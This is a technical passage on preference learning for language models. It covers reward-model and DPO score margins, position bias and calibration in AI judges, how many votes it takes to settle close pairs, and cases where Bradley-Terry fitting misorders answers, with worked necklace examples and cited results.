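A reward model estimates the margin as the difference between its scores for the two answers, r(A) − r(B). Unlike a rating gap, this difference is already in log-odds units if the Bradley-Terry model holds. Training the reward model takes most of the effort. After that, each answer needs only one run of the model, however many other answers it is compared with.

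The difference in reward scores is only as reliable a measure of the margin as the training labels allow. If the reward model was trained on one vote per pair, it has to estimate the split of opinion from similar pairs. A difference near zero can mean that people are divided or that the model cannot distinguish the answers. A large difference can come from a bias learned in training, such as scoring longer answers higher.

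Reward models of this type often get even the sign of the margin wrong on hard comparisons. *CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists results for eight earlier models. The best on average, with 70 billion parameters, picked the designated better answer 95.1% of the time on RewardBench, a general test. On two harder tests, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, it scored 73.8% and 70.2%, where guessing would score 50%. These tests designate one answer in each pair as better, so the errors do not come from counting a 55:45 split as a mistake.

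A policy's own probabilities also provide a score difference. Li, whose note on pairwise reference alignment came up earlier, tested what the size of that difference adds to its sign. The experiment used eight Qwen2.5 models, at four sizes with and without instruction tuning, and 5,120 RewardBench pairs. Each answer's score was its average log-probability per token, and the signed margin was the preferred answer's score minus the rejected one's. The larger models gave these results:

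| Model | Preferred answer scores higher | Mean signed margin |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 69.3% | 0.165 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 72.3% | 0.267 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.6% | 0.201 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.1% | 0.350 |

The tuned 3B model and the untuned 7B model are indistinguishable by sign alone, but their mean margins differ by about a third, and the 95% intervals do not overlap. The tuned model separates the answers more widely but ranks no more of them correctly, so measuring only the sign would miss this effect of instruction tuning.

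That is a gain, but it doesn't help much with close pairs, because the mean can rise when the model increases the margin on pairs it already ranked correctly. One pair whose margin rises from 2 to 3 adds as much to the total as ten pairs whose margins rise from −0.05 to +0.05. Li also warns that a few improbable word sequences can dominate the average, and that the sample needed for a given precision grows with the square of the margin's range. If margins span 2 units, 738 pairs are enough to estimate the mean to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. If they span 20 units, the same bound requires about 74,000. The quantity being averaged is also the model's likelihood gap, which reflects wording and formatting as well as anything people care about.

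### An AI judge's log-odds

A language model can also compare the answers directly. Its prompt contains the question, both answers and an instruction to reply with A or B. Before it replies, the model assigns a probability to each verdict, and these give a signed confidence margin:

c = ln( P(verdict for A) / P(verdict for B) )

A positive c means the judge favours A. *CAMEL* uses the absolute value of c as its confidence score. That works for deciding when a judge should reconsider, but it doesn't show which answer the judge favoured.

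This measure requires one generated token per pair and access to the judge model's token probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide. Without that access, a developer can ask the judge about each pair many times and count its verdicts, which requires correspondingly more generated tokens.

The main thing that c confuses with preference is position. Many AI judges favour whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. Zhang and colleagues show in *BayesJudge* how judging each pair in both orders separates the two effects. Let A and B always name the same answers, whatever the order. Write s for the judge's preference for A and b for the advantage of coming first. Then

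c₁ = s + b, when A comes first

c₂ = s − b, when B comes first

Adding and subtracting gives

s = (c₁ + c₂) / 2

b = (c₁ − c₂) / 2

In the necklace example, with invented numbers, the judge gives a 73% probability to the verdict for gold when gold comes first, so c₁ = 1.0. When silver comes first, it gives gold 35%, so c₂ = −0.6. The average is s = 0.2 and the position effect is b = 0.8. The estimated margin corresponds to a 55% preference for gold, the same as among the hundred human judges. Either order alone would have been misleading, since the first suggests a 73% majority for gold and the second a 65% majority for silver.

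The next table keeps b at 0.8 and varies the preference.

| s | Implied share for gold | c₁, gold first | c₂, silver first | Verdicts in the two orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 45% | 0.6 | −1.0 | gold, silver |
| 0 | 50% | 0.8 | −0.8 | gold, silver |
| 0.2 | 55% | 1.0 | −0.6 | gold, silver |
| 1.1 | 75% | 1.9 | 0.3 | gold, gold |

Swapping the order of the answers flips the verdict whenever b is larger than s in absolute value. For this judge, that happens on every pair with a majority below 69%. In the first three rows, the first-shown answer wins in both orders, so a developer who collects only verdicts can't tell a slight preference for silver from a slight preference for gold. Many evaluations treat such a split as a tie, which is safer than trusting one order but discards the sign of the margin. Averaging the log-odds over the two orders preserves the sign.

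Averaging the two orders removes only bias that reverses when the answers swap positions. A judge that favours long answers does so in either position, so that bias stays in s. The formula also needs probabilities, but the judges in the *BayesJudge* experiments returned only verdicts. For each of these judges, *BayesJudge* estimates a single position effect by pooling many swapped pairs.

### How large is the position effect?

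The order in which a model judge sees two answers changes its verdict often enough to matter when measuring a margin. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) had four small open models judge 534 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, showing each pair in both orders. Between 32% and 50% of the verdicts changed with the order, depending on the model. On 1,802 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, the figure was 17% to 38%. The models ran without randomness, and repeating 100 of the comparisons in the same order changed no verdicts, so the changes came from the order.

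*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found similar rates of inconsistent verdicts on 1,120 pairs: 76% for Llama3-8B, 44% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 25% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. These are all small or inexpensive models, and frontier models may well do better.

Verdicts that flip are also less reliable. In the experiment by Shaik and colleagues, the judges' original verdicts on JudgeBench were correct 60% to 69% of the time when they didn't flip, but only 47% to 51% of the time when they did.

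The direction of position bias depends on the judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first-shown answer on 21 of 29 questions, while GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could be chance. Gondara and colleagues used 500 comparisons per judge to separate preference from position in graded verdicts. On a scale from −2 to +2, position shifted the verdicts of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B towards the second answer by 0.33 each. It shifted Nemotron-30B's towards the first by 0.89, nearly the distance from "the same" to "slightly better".

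The evidence suggests that a judge's bias varies between pairs, so measuring it once and subtracting it from every c can't replace running the second order. When Gondara and colleagues showed the judges two copies of one answer, DeepSeek called it a tie 96% of the time and Qwen almost always, so their bias towards the second answer nearly disappeared. The JudgeBench results are also evidence against a constant bias. If b were the same positive number for every pair, exactly the pairs with c₁ between 0 and 2b would flip, and one order would be enough to identify them. Shaik and colleagues trained a predictor on the log-odds from one order, together with the verdict, the answer lengths and the judge's stated confidence. Given one pair that flips and one that doesn't, it picked out the flipping pair 51% to 78% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. A predictor that used the model's internal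 activations did better, at 62% to 85%, but that is still not accurate enough to replace judging an important close pair in both orders.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) states that position bias is most pronounced when the answers are close in quality. Some of this would occur even if the bias b were no larger on close pairs, because the same bias flips more pairs when the margin s is smaller.

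Results from Li and colleagues can be roughly compared with the necklace margin. They asked each judge, in both orders, for the probability that the second-shown answer was better. For a judge without position bias, the two probabilities add up to 1. When the probabilities were computed from the verdict log-odds, the sum was off by an average of 0.34 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.19 for Gemma-2-9B. On an evenly matched pair, an error of δ corresponds to a position effect of ln((1 + δ)/(1 − δ)), or about 0.7 for Qwen and 0.4 for Gemma. After they trained both models to predict vote shares, the error fell to about 0.10, which still corresponds to a position effect of 0.2, as large as the margin between gold and silver.

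### Does a judge's confidence match the share of people who agree?

A judge's confidence helps predict whether its verdict is correct. Zhu and colleagues measured the confidence of Qwen3-14B, as the absolute value of c, on three preference datasets, one general, one of code and one of mathematics. In all three, accuracy rose steadily with confidence, and the errors clustered among the low-confidence verdicts. They used this to build *CAMEL*, a judge that gives a one-token verdict and, only if its confidence is below 5, writes a reflection and a second verdict. A confidence of 5 means the judge gave its verdict a probability of 99.3%, so even fairly confident verdicts trigger a reflection.

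| Version of the judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-token verdict only | 90.5% | 74.8% | 65.2% |
| Reflects when confidence is below 5 | 92.4% | 81.9% | 69.1% |
| Always reflects | 92.8% | 84.2% | 71.6% |

Reflecting only on the less confident verdicts achieves between 61% and 83% of the improvement, depending on the test. The rest, which is 2.5 percentage points on JudgeBench, must come from reflecting on verdicts that the judge gave with at least 99.3% confidence. A highly confident verdict can therefore still be wrong. Some of the confidence may also be position bias, because the score is measured with the answers in only one order. In the necklace example, the confidence is 1.0 in one order and 0.6 in the other, although the underlying preference is 0.2 in both.

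Testing whether a judge's 55% confidence means that 55% of people agree requires several votes per pair. These accuracy tests have only one right label per pair, so low confidence shows that the judge is prone to error, not that people disagree.

Li and colleagues ran such a check with simulated voters. Gemini-2.5-Flash voted ten times on each of 1,000 pairs, adopting a randomly chosen persona each time, and Li and colleagues compared other models' probabilities with the resulting vote shares. For Gemma-2-9B, probabilities from the verdict log-odds had a mean squared error of 0.116, which is a typical error of 34 percentage points. Sampling 30 verdicts from the same model did no better, with a mean squared error of 0.122, and 30 samples barely improved on ten. Repeated sampling measures how consistent one model's verdicts are, rather than how a population's votes would divide.

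Temperature scaling shows that errors in the size of c can be separate from errors in its sign. It divides all the log-odds by one constant, chosen on held-out data, so it cannot change which answer the model prefers. Gemma's agreement with the majority stayed at 80.7%, but its squared error fell from 0.116 to 0.084 because the original log-odds were too extreme. The best of the models that Li and colleagues trained on the votes reached 87.1% agreement and a squared error of 0.076, which is still a typical miss of 28 percentage points. Noise from having only ten votes per pair can account for at most 0.025 of that squared error on average. Subtracting that much still leaves a typical miss of about 23 points, far too large to tell 55% from 45%. These errors are averaged over clear and close pairs, so the error on close pairs alone could be larger or smaller.

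Direct evidence on people and close pairs is thinner. Some of it is arithmetic. Two randomly chosen judges agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

which is 82% for a 90% majority, 62.5% for a 75% majority and 50.5% for a 55% majority. On the necklace pair, then, two judges would agree hardly more often than two coins, even if every judge were careful and sincere. Low agreement on a close pair is no evidence of bad judging. Agreement alone also cannot reveal the sign, since 55:45 and 45:55 produce the same rate.

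Several studies have tested whether models become less certain where people disagree, mostly on classification tasks rather than answer pairs. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) grouped questions about court opinions by how three human annotators had split, and found that models chose "unknown or hard to say" more often as human agreement fell. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) compared how concentrated a model's probabilities were with how much human annotators agreed. On one dataset, human agreement rose as the probabilities became more concentrated for two of the models, but the link was weaker and unsteady for Qwen3-32B. A model's uncertainty can therefore help to find contested items, depending on the model, but a probability of 55% doesn't mean that 55% of people would choose that answer.

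*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) comes closest to a test on pairs. People and an AI judge each decided which of two stories was more similar to a third, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. When the judge gave its highest rating, it agreed with confident annotators about 95% to 97% of the time and with unconfident ones about 67% of the time. The judge gave that rating on 69 sets of stories, most of the total, so its confidence did little to identify the comparisons that people found hard.

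## Does more data settle which of two close answers is preferred?

Most preference datasets hold one judgment per pair. If 51% of judges prefer A, that judgment will favor B 49% of the time. More votes on the same pair eventually reveal the majority, but a slight majority takes hundreds or thousands of votes to detect. More pairs help only if the model can apply what it learns from one pair to another. In some cases, the model still ranks the two answers in the wrong order even with unlimited data.

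### How many votes a slight majority takes

Suppose n judges drawn at random vote on a pair, and a share p of the population prefers A. The number of votes for A averages np, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). B wins the vote if that number falls below n/2. When n is large, the bell curve gives

chance of a wrong majority ≈ Φ( −(p − ½)√n / √(p(1 − p)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Since Φ(−1.645) is 5%, the number of votes that brings the risk down to 5% is

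n ≈ 2.71 × p(1 − p) / (p − ½)²

For the necklace pair, with p = 0.55, this gives about 270 votes. For p = 0.51 it gives about 6,800.

| Judges who prefer A | Wrong after 1 vote | Wrong after 3 votes | Wrong after 101 votes | Votes for a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 49% | 48.5% | 42% | 6,800 |
| 55% | 45% | 43% | 16% | 270 |
| 60% | 40% | 35% | 2% | 65 |
| 75% | 25% | 16% | under 0.1% | 9 |
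| 90% | 10% | 3% | under 0.1% | 3 |

Near a tie, the formula simplifies to n ≈ 10.8/m², so halving the margin quadruples the number of votes needed. If judges split 55:45 on all of the roughly 61,000 pairs in UltraFeedback, identifying the majority's choice in every pair, with a 5% risk of error on each, would take about 16 million votes.

The sign of m is hard to estimate on close pairs because m is small, not because the estimates are noisy. With n votes, the standard error of the estimated log-odds is about 1/√(np(1 − p)), which is smallest at an even split. A hundred votes estimate m to within about 0.2 on a 55:45 pair and about 1.0 on a 99:1 pair. But the true margins are 0.20 and 4.60, so the error often changes the sign of the estimate on the 55:45 pair but not on the 99:1 pair.

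### Pooling votes across similar pairs

Nobody collects 270 votes per pair, so in practice models depend on pooling votes across pairs. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts reward modelling with a chatbot leaderboard that ranked 130 language models from more than 1.7 million comparisons, with each model taking part in over 26,000 on average. A reward model has to score individual answers, and an answer typically appears in only one comparison, which is too few to estimate a separate score for it.

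A reward model can still learn because it computes the score from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt and answer together. Answers with similar embeddings get similar scores, so a vote on one pair also shifts the scores of others. In DPO, a vote on one pair also affects other pairs, because every answer's probability depends on the same model parameters.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 prompts that ask whether a gold or a silver necklace would suit a particular person. Each prompt has one vote, and on each prompt 55% of judges prefer gold. If the model represents the choice of metal as one feature with one weight, all 1,000 votes help determine that weight's sign, and the chance of getting it wrong is under 0.1%. If the sign is right, the model ranks the two answers correctly on all 1,000 prompts, even though about 450 of the labels are for silver.

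Now suppose 55% of judges prefer gold on 900 of the prompts, but 55% prefer silver on the other 100, where the recipient is a teenager. Gold's overall share is 54%. A model that ignores the recipient's age learns a slight preference for gold everywhere, and more prompts in the same proportions make it more likely to settle on gold, which is the wrong answer for teenagers. A model that takes age into account can get both right, but it has only 100 votes for teenagers, and with a 55% preference the majority of 100 votes is wrong about 16% of the time. If a preference depends on a detail that no other pair shares, pooling can't help.

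Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained on embeddings approaches the true preference probabilities if those vary smoothly with the embedding, but the guaranteed rate can be very slow. Leaving out logarithmic factors, their bound on the error shrinks like n^(−s/(s + D)), where n is the number of comparisons, s reflects how smooth and regular the true probabilities are, and D is the number of dimensions in the embedding. With s = 2 and D = 14, the exponent is 1/8, so halving the bound takes 256 times as many comparisons. Language models' embeddings often have thousands of dimensions, but the bound covers the worst case, and real preferences may depend on far fewer directions.

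Their guarantee about the order of answers does not cover close pairs. It assumes that judges pick the better answer more reliably as the gap between the true scores grows, starting from 50% when there is no gap. To limit the share of pairs that the reward model misorders, the theorem requires judges to be right more often than some threshold on nearly all pairs. That threshold is above 90% for every error level the theorem covers, so a pair that judges split 55:45 must be one of the exceptions.

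### An order survives an error smaller than its margin

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give a bound that connects pooling errors to margins. Write Δ* for the true difference between two answers' scores and Δ for the learned difference. The two have the same sign whenever

|Δ − Δ*| < |Δ*|

For the necklace pair, Δ* is 0.20. An error of 0.15 in either direction leaves the learned difference at 0.05 or 0.35, so gold stays ahead. An error of 0.30 in silver's favour would leave it at −0.10, putting silver ahead. The same error would not change the order of a pair whose Δ* is 2. An error smaller than Δ* is sufficient to preserve the order but not necessary, because an error of 0.30 in gold's favour also preserves it.

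The accuracy of a reward model, meaning the share of test pairs that it puts in the right order, is therefore at least the share of pairs on which the error is smaller than the margin. The full bound follows by choosing a threshold k, counting the pairs with margins of at least k, and subtracting the pairs whose errors might exceed k:

accuracy ≥ (share of pairs with |Δ*| ≥ k) − (mean squared error of Δ) / k²

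This holds for any k, so the best choice of k gives the strongest guarantee. Suppose 90% of pairs have a margin of 1, 10% have a margin of 0.2, and the mean squared error is 0.01, a typical error of 0.1. Setting k = 1 guarantees 0.90 − 0.01, or 89%. Setting k = 0.2 includes the close pairs but guarantees only 1 − 0.25, or 75%. The best guarantee therefore covers only the clear pairs. Including the close pairs gives a stronger guarantee only once the typical error falls below about 0.065, roughly a third of their margin.

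Pukdee and colleagues also show that the mean squared error falls as comparisons accumulate. For a model of fixed size, their bound on this error typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons. Halving k with the same guarantee would then take sixteen times as many comparisons, compared with four times as many when judges vote directly on one pair. These figures differ partly because the general bound is loose, so the difference is not a prediction.

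### Connectivity

The same bound divides the error term by a quantity called connectivity. Take any two score functions f and g that the model could learn. Compare how much they disagree about the training pairs with how much they disagree about the answers in the test. Connectivity is the smallest value of

(mean squared disagreement on the training pairs) / (variance of f − g across the test answers)

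over all such f and g. When it is low, two very different sets of scores can fit the training comparisons almost equally well.

Suppose four gifts are possible answers to one prompt: a gold necklace, a silver necklace, a book and a scarf. Judges compare the two necklaces with each other and the book with the scarf, but never a necklace with the book or the scarf. If the model can set each score separately, adding 5 to both necklaces' scores doesn't change its prediction for any training comparison. Because no comparison connects the two pairs, no number of votes within them will show whether the gold necklace beats the book. A few direct comparisons between a necklace and the book would fix that.

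Pukdee and colleagues tested the roles of margin and connectivity on synthetic data. They created 16 random items that served as both prompts and answers. A small neural network defined the true scores, all between −1 and 1. They then generated comparisons from those scores and trained a second network of the same shape on the comparisons.

To isolate the effect of the margin, Pukdee and colleagues replaced each prompt's true scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, which widened the smallest gap between two answers to 0.125. Accuracy rose substantially, mostly when there were few comparisons, and the advantage was greatest on the pairs with the smallest original margins. With more comparisons, the accuracy of the two versions converged. A gap of 0.125 still means a split of only 53 to 47, which would take about 690 votes to settle for a pair on its own, so the improvement shows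 how much a small increase in the margin can help. But the experiment changed the preferences, which a developer can't do. Pukdee and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to measure or increase the margin in practice, since the true scores are what training is supposed to find.

In another experiment, the researchers varied how the rejected answers were chosen. Choosing mostly very bad or mostly very good ones lowered connectivity. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

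They then multiplied the true scores by different constants and, for each constant, chose the rejected answers to maximise connectivity. Connectivity rose every time, but accuracy improved only when the constant was large, which made the margins wide. With a small constant, the margins were too narrow for better-chosen comparisons to help. So when all the answers are close, changing which ones judges compare does not replace the need for more votes.

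For their test on real data, they took 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, trained a linear reward model on embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and evaluated it on UltraFeedback pairs that another reward model had relabelled.

| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity to the test (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
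| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF may have low connectivity because they concentrate on safety, while the test covers general instructions. SHP has the smallest margins but performs better than both. UltraFeedback performs best, with larger margins than SHP but less connectivity.

This fits the theory, but four datasets are not much evidence, and UltraFeedback also has an advantage because it matches the test. PKU-SafeRLHF had about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity but did no worse. The margins also come from the trained reward models, not from votes. A margin of 10 would mean over 99.9% of judges agree, which is implausible as an average for real opinion. None of these figures shows how the models did on pairs where people are nearly evenly split.

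### Why average accuracy can hide the close pairs

Developers usually watch the training loss and the average accuracy, and both can look nearly perfect while every close pair is in the wrong order. Wills and colleagues connect the two with what they call a calibration inequality. Let L be the expected DPO loss of a model and L* the lowest loss that any predictor could reach. Let P be its contextual preference accuracy, the measure from the first section that counts individual judgments, and P* the best possible value. Then

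P* − P ≤ √2 × √(L − L*)

The proof of the inequality starts with a single pair, for which a share p of judges prefers A and the model predicts a share q = σ(d). The loss on this pair exceeds its minimum by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between p and q, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, which is at least 2(p − q)². If d has the wrong sign, the model agrees with the minority, which lowers its accuracy by |2p − 1|. In that case p and q lie on opposite sides of one half, so |2p − 1| is less than 2|p − q|. Combining these bounds and averaging over all pairs gives the inequality.

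So when the loss is close to its minimum, the average accuracy must be close to its best value. If the loss is 0.005 above the minimum, accuracy is within 10 percentage points of the best.

Predicting the wrong preference lowers accuracy less when the margin is smaller. The loss is 80 points on a 90:10 pair, 10 points on a 55:45 pair and 2 points on a 51:49 pair. If 80% of the pairs in a dataset split 90:10 and 20% split 51:49, the best possible accuracy is 82.2%. A model that gets every clear pair right and every close pair wrong scores 81.8%. If it predicts 49% where the true share is 51%, its average training loss is about 0.00016 above the minimum. A developer would not notice from either number that a fifth of the pairs are in the wrong order.

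The inequality limits how many pairs can be ranked wrongly at a given margin. If accuracy is within half a percentage point of the best possible, at most 5% of all pairs can have a majority of at least 55% and still be ranked wrongly, because each such error lowers accuracy on that pair by at least 10 percentage points. For majorities of at least 51%, the limit is 25%.

Wills and colleagues also bound the loss that results from a finite number of comparisons, but the part of their bound that covers sampling error is very loose for this purpose. With scores confined to between −1 and 1, and 95% confidence, one of its terms alone requires about 1.3 million comparisons to guarantee accuracy within 10 points of the best, and about 13 billion for one point. Trained models presumably do far better than this worst-case guarantee. Still, at the size of existing datasets, the theory doesn't guarantee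 the right sign for a slight preference, and even the right sign may not overcome the reference policy's preference for B.

### When unlimited votes put the wrong answer first

In the cases so far, more votes have always helped, if slowly. They stop helping when giving each answer a single score cannot fit the judges' preferences. Suppose a prompt has three answers, and the population's log-odds of preferring A to B are 0.1, B to C 1.0, and A to C 0.5. Majorities then prefer A to B, A to C, and B to C, which gives the consistent order A, B, C.

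The Bradley-Terry fit nevertheless puts B first if the data compare every pair equally often. The slope of the loss with respect to A's score is the number of wins that the model predicts for A minus the number that A actually has. At the minimum these are equal for every answer. Since an answer's predicted wins rise with its score, the answer with more actual wins gets the higher score. Counting each pair as one comparison, divided according to the judges' shares, the totals are

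A: 0.525 + 0.622 = 1.147

B: 0.475 + 0.731 = 1.206

C: 0.378 + 0.269 = 0.646

B loses narrowly to A but beats C by more than A does, and that puts it ahead.

| Pair | True log-odds | Judges who agree | Fitted log-odds | Fitted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.10 | 52.5% | −0.08 | 48.0% |
| B over C | 1.00 | 73.1% | 0.78 | 68.6% |
| A over C | 0.50 | 62.2% | 0.70 | 66.8% |

With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives A and B equal probability, perfect training on these comparisons gives B 69% of the pair's probability. Training only on the comparisons between A and B would give A 73%. More votes in the same proportions only bring the model closer to the values in the fitted column.

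Pukdee and colleagues describe this fit as a projection. Apart from a constant, the loss is the average divergence between the judges' shares and the model's, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. Training finds the closest set of shares that a single score per answer can produce. In the example, A ranks first if judges compare A with B more than about 2.2 times as often as they compare each of the other pairs. The order of two close answers can therefore depend on the developer's sampling plan, even if no judge's opinion changes.

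They checked the projection result by building two synthetic populations with the same best-fitting scores. A single score per answer could represent the first population exactly, but not the second. After 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were close to the best-fitting scores in both cases. The predicted shares were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the first population and 6.6 for the second, which is more than the 5-point difference between 55% and an even split.

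They also give a condition to check in real data. The Bradley-Terry model holds if, for each prompt, the chosen and rejected answers come from two independent sources. Datasets where someone writes the chosen answer by editing the rejected one break this condition, so there is more reason to doubt the model there.

### Triangle-curl

Wills and colleagues measure how badly preferences violate the Bradley-Terry assumption by going around a triangle of answers and adding up the log-odds:

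curl = (A over B) + (B over C) + (C over A)

If each log-odds is a difference of two scores, every score appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the log-odds sum to zero. In the example the sum is 0.1 + 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.6. For it to be zero, A would have to beat C by 1.1 in log-odds, a 75% majority instead of 62%.

To see how this reverses a close pair, take the nearest score differences in the least-squares sense, which are close to the ones that DPO's loss selects. When all three pairs count equally, this projection spreads the curl evenly around the triangle and subtracts 0.2 from each step:

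A over B: 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1

B over C: 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8

C over A: −0.5 − 0.2 = −0.7

A shift of 0.2 barely affects B's lead over C, but it is twice A's lead over B. With three equally weighted answers, a shift against the preferred answer reverses the order of any pair whose margin is less than a third of the curl. A small violation of the assumption can therefore reverse close pairs without changing the order of clear ones.

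A population's triangle-curl is the average squared curl over random triples of answers. Here a random triple, with repeats allowed, contains all three answers two times in nine and then has a squared curl of 0.36. Triples with a repeat have a curl of zero, so the triangle-curl is 0.36 × 2/9 = 0.08. Wills and colleagues prove that triangle-curl is zero exactly when the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model. They also prove that the loss remaining under the best possible scores is at most 1/24 of the triangle-curl, or 0.0033 here. The actual loss is about 0.0030. If the shares and predictions stay away from 0 and 1, that loss also has a positive lower limit, however many comparisons the data contain. They leave estimating triangle-curl from real data to future work, so it is unknown how often it is large enough to reverse close pairs.

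### Majority-vote labels

One remedy is to count the votes on each pair and train only on the winner. Xiao, Shi and colleagues analyse this using voting theory in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025). A Condorcet winner is an answer that beats every other answer in a head-to-head majority vote, and a method is Condorcet consistent if it always ranks such an answer first. Standard reward modelling with equal numbers of votes per pair is not Condorcet consistent, because it ranks answers by their total share of wins, known as the Borda count. In the example, A is the Condorcet winner, but B has the higher Borda count.

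After majority voting, each pair contributes a single win, however narrow the majority. A has two wins, B has one and C has none, so the scores follow the order A, B, C. Xiao and colleagues prove that this procedure always ranks a Condorcet winner first, and that it reproduces the whole majority order if there is one. If the majorities form a cycle, an answer can rank below one that it beats. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all three get the same score, even when each majority is two to one.

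They use the same reasoning to explain why RLHF works despite its theoretical faults. Judges at OpenAI ranked four to nine answers per prompt, so comparisons among three or more answers are common, but usually only one person labels each pair. In that case, the recorded share of judges who prefer one answer to the other is always 0 or 1. The Borda count then equals the number of wins, so training ranks the Condorcet winner first.

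Condorcet consistency guarantees only the winner among the recorded labels, however, and when a preference is slight, sampling error can make that winner differ from the population's. Suppose a different judge labels each of the three pairs in the example. A wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.525 × 0.622, or 33%. B wins both of its own 35% of the time, C does so 10% of the time, and the labels form a cycle in the remaining 22%. B is therefore the overall winner in the labels slightly more often than A, even though A is favored in both of its comparisons.

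Majority labels help only if there are enough votes to get the majority right. A is preferred to B 52.5% of the time, so about 1,080 votes are needed to keep the risk of a wrong majority to 5%. A over C needs about 42 votes, and B over C about ten. Xiao and colleagues name the need for many more labellers and more data as the main limitation of their proposal.

Taking a majority vote before training preserves the order of the answers, but it also discards the size of every margin. Training then treats A's 52.5% majority as if it were unanimous, so the model doesn't learn to match how opinion is divided. Xiao and colleagues themselves raise the concern that if three voters prefer one answer and two prefer another, a model that generates only the majority's choice ignores the other two.

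### When the policy cannot express the preferences

Many datasets have only two answers per prompt, so no triangle can form within a prompt. A reversal is still possible because a language model cannot set each answer's probability independently. It has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, and changing a parameter to raise one answer's probability changes others too.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can reverse a preference even with unlimited comparisons, judges who follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and training that finds the true minimum of the loss. Under these conditions, DPO projects the judges' scores onto the scores that the policy can express, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data.

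Their example has three answers. In terms of necklaces, let platinum have a true score of 3, gold 2 and silver 1. The policy has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities are in the proportions

gold : platinum : silver = e^θ : e^(−θ) : 1

The policy starts at θ = 0, with equal probabilities. Raising θ makes gold more probable relative to silver and platinum less probable, so no value of θ favours both over silver. If nearly all the comparisons are between gold and silver, the loss is lowest when βθ equals gold's lead over silver, which is 1. With β = 1, the trained policy gives gold 67%, silver 24% and platinum 9%. Platinum, the best answer, is now the least probable, and the average score has fallen from 2 to about 1.85.

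Platinum's lead over gold is 1, so 73% of judges prefer platinum, which isn't a slight preference. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, DPO correctly makes platinum the most probable answer. The order of platinum and gold reverses once the data include more than about 3.6 times as many comparisons of gold with silver as of each other pair. A smaller lead would generally take less imbalance to reverse.

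RLHF with an accurate reward model avoids the error here. It uses the same one-parameter policy but maximises the policy's average score minus the penalty, and the average score rises when θ falls. Gopalan and colleagues point out that maximising this objective can't lower the average score below its starting value. DPO has no such guarantee, because its loss rewards accurate predictions on the compared pairs regardless of the effect on the other answers.

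A one-parameter policy is a very crude stand-in for a language model. It proves that the reversal can happen, but doesn't show how often it happens in models with billions of parameters. Gopalan and colleagues offer indirect evidence from a modified method, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to each answer's score during training to account for what the policy can't express. A penalty restricts these numbers to adjustments that would not change the result of RLHF, at least while the policy stays near the reference.

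Llama-3.1-8B answered 25.4% of the difficult multiple-choice questions in MMLU-Pro correctly before fine-tuning. After training on UltraFeedback, it answered 27.1% correctly with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When it was trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, it reached 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO's improvement over DPO is what one would expect if limited flexibility were holding DPO back. But each question has one correct answer, so the preference for it is clear, and the results don't show whether AuxDPO puts more close pairs in the right order.

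## Does fine-tuning in practice put the preferred answer on top?

Preference training rarely changes which of two answers is more probable. Chen and colleagues measured the ranking accuracy of more than a dozen open models on six preference datasets, sampling 1,000 examples from each. On five of the six, accuracy was about 60% or lower, with or without preference training. The table shows four models on AlpacaFarm's validation set, leaving out tied pairs. The per-token columns compare average log-probabilities instead of whole-answer probabilities.

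| Model | Whole answer, before | Whole answer, after | Per token, before | Per token, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 7B (DPO) | 41.9% | 42.1% | 53.2% | 53.4% |
| Zephyr 7B (DPO) | 41.5% | 42.1% | 54.5% | 54.3% |
| Llama 2 7B (RLHF) | 42.1% | 40.2% | 53.0% | 53.4% |
| Gemma 7B (RLHF) | 40.4% | 39.1% | 53.6% | 55.6% |

For Llama 2 and Gemma, "before" means the pre-trained model, so the change also includes the effect of supervised fine-tuning. For Tulu and Zephyr, it means the model just before DPO, and DPO changed their accuracy by at most 0.6 points.

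The exception was a synthetic dataset on which most models scored above 90% per token. Models without preference training also scored above 90%, so the high scores are not evidence that the training works.

### What length normalisation changes

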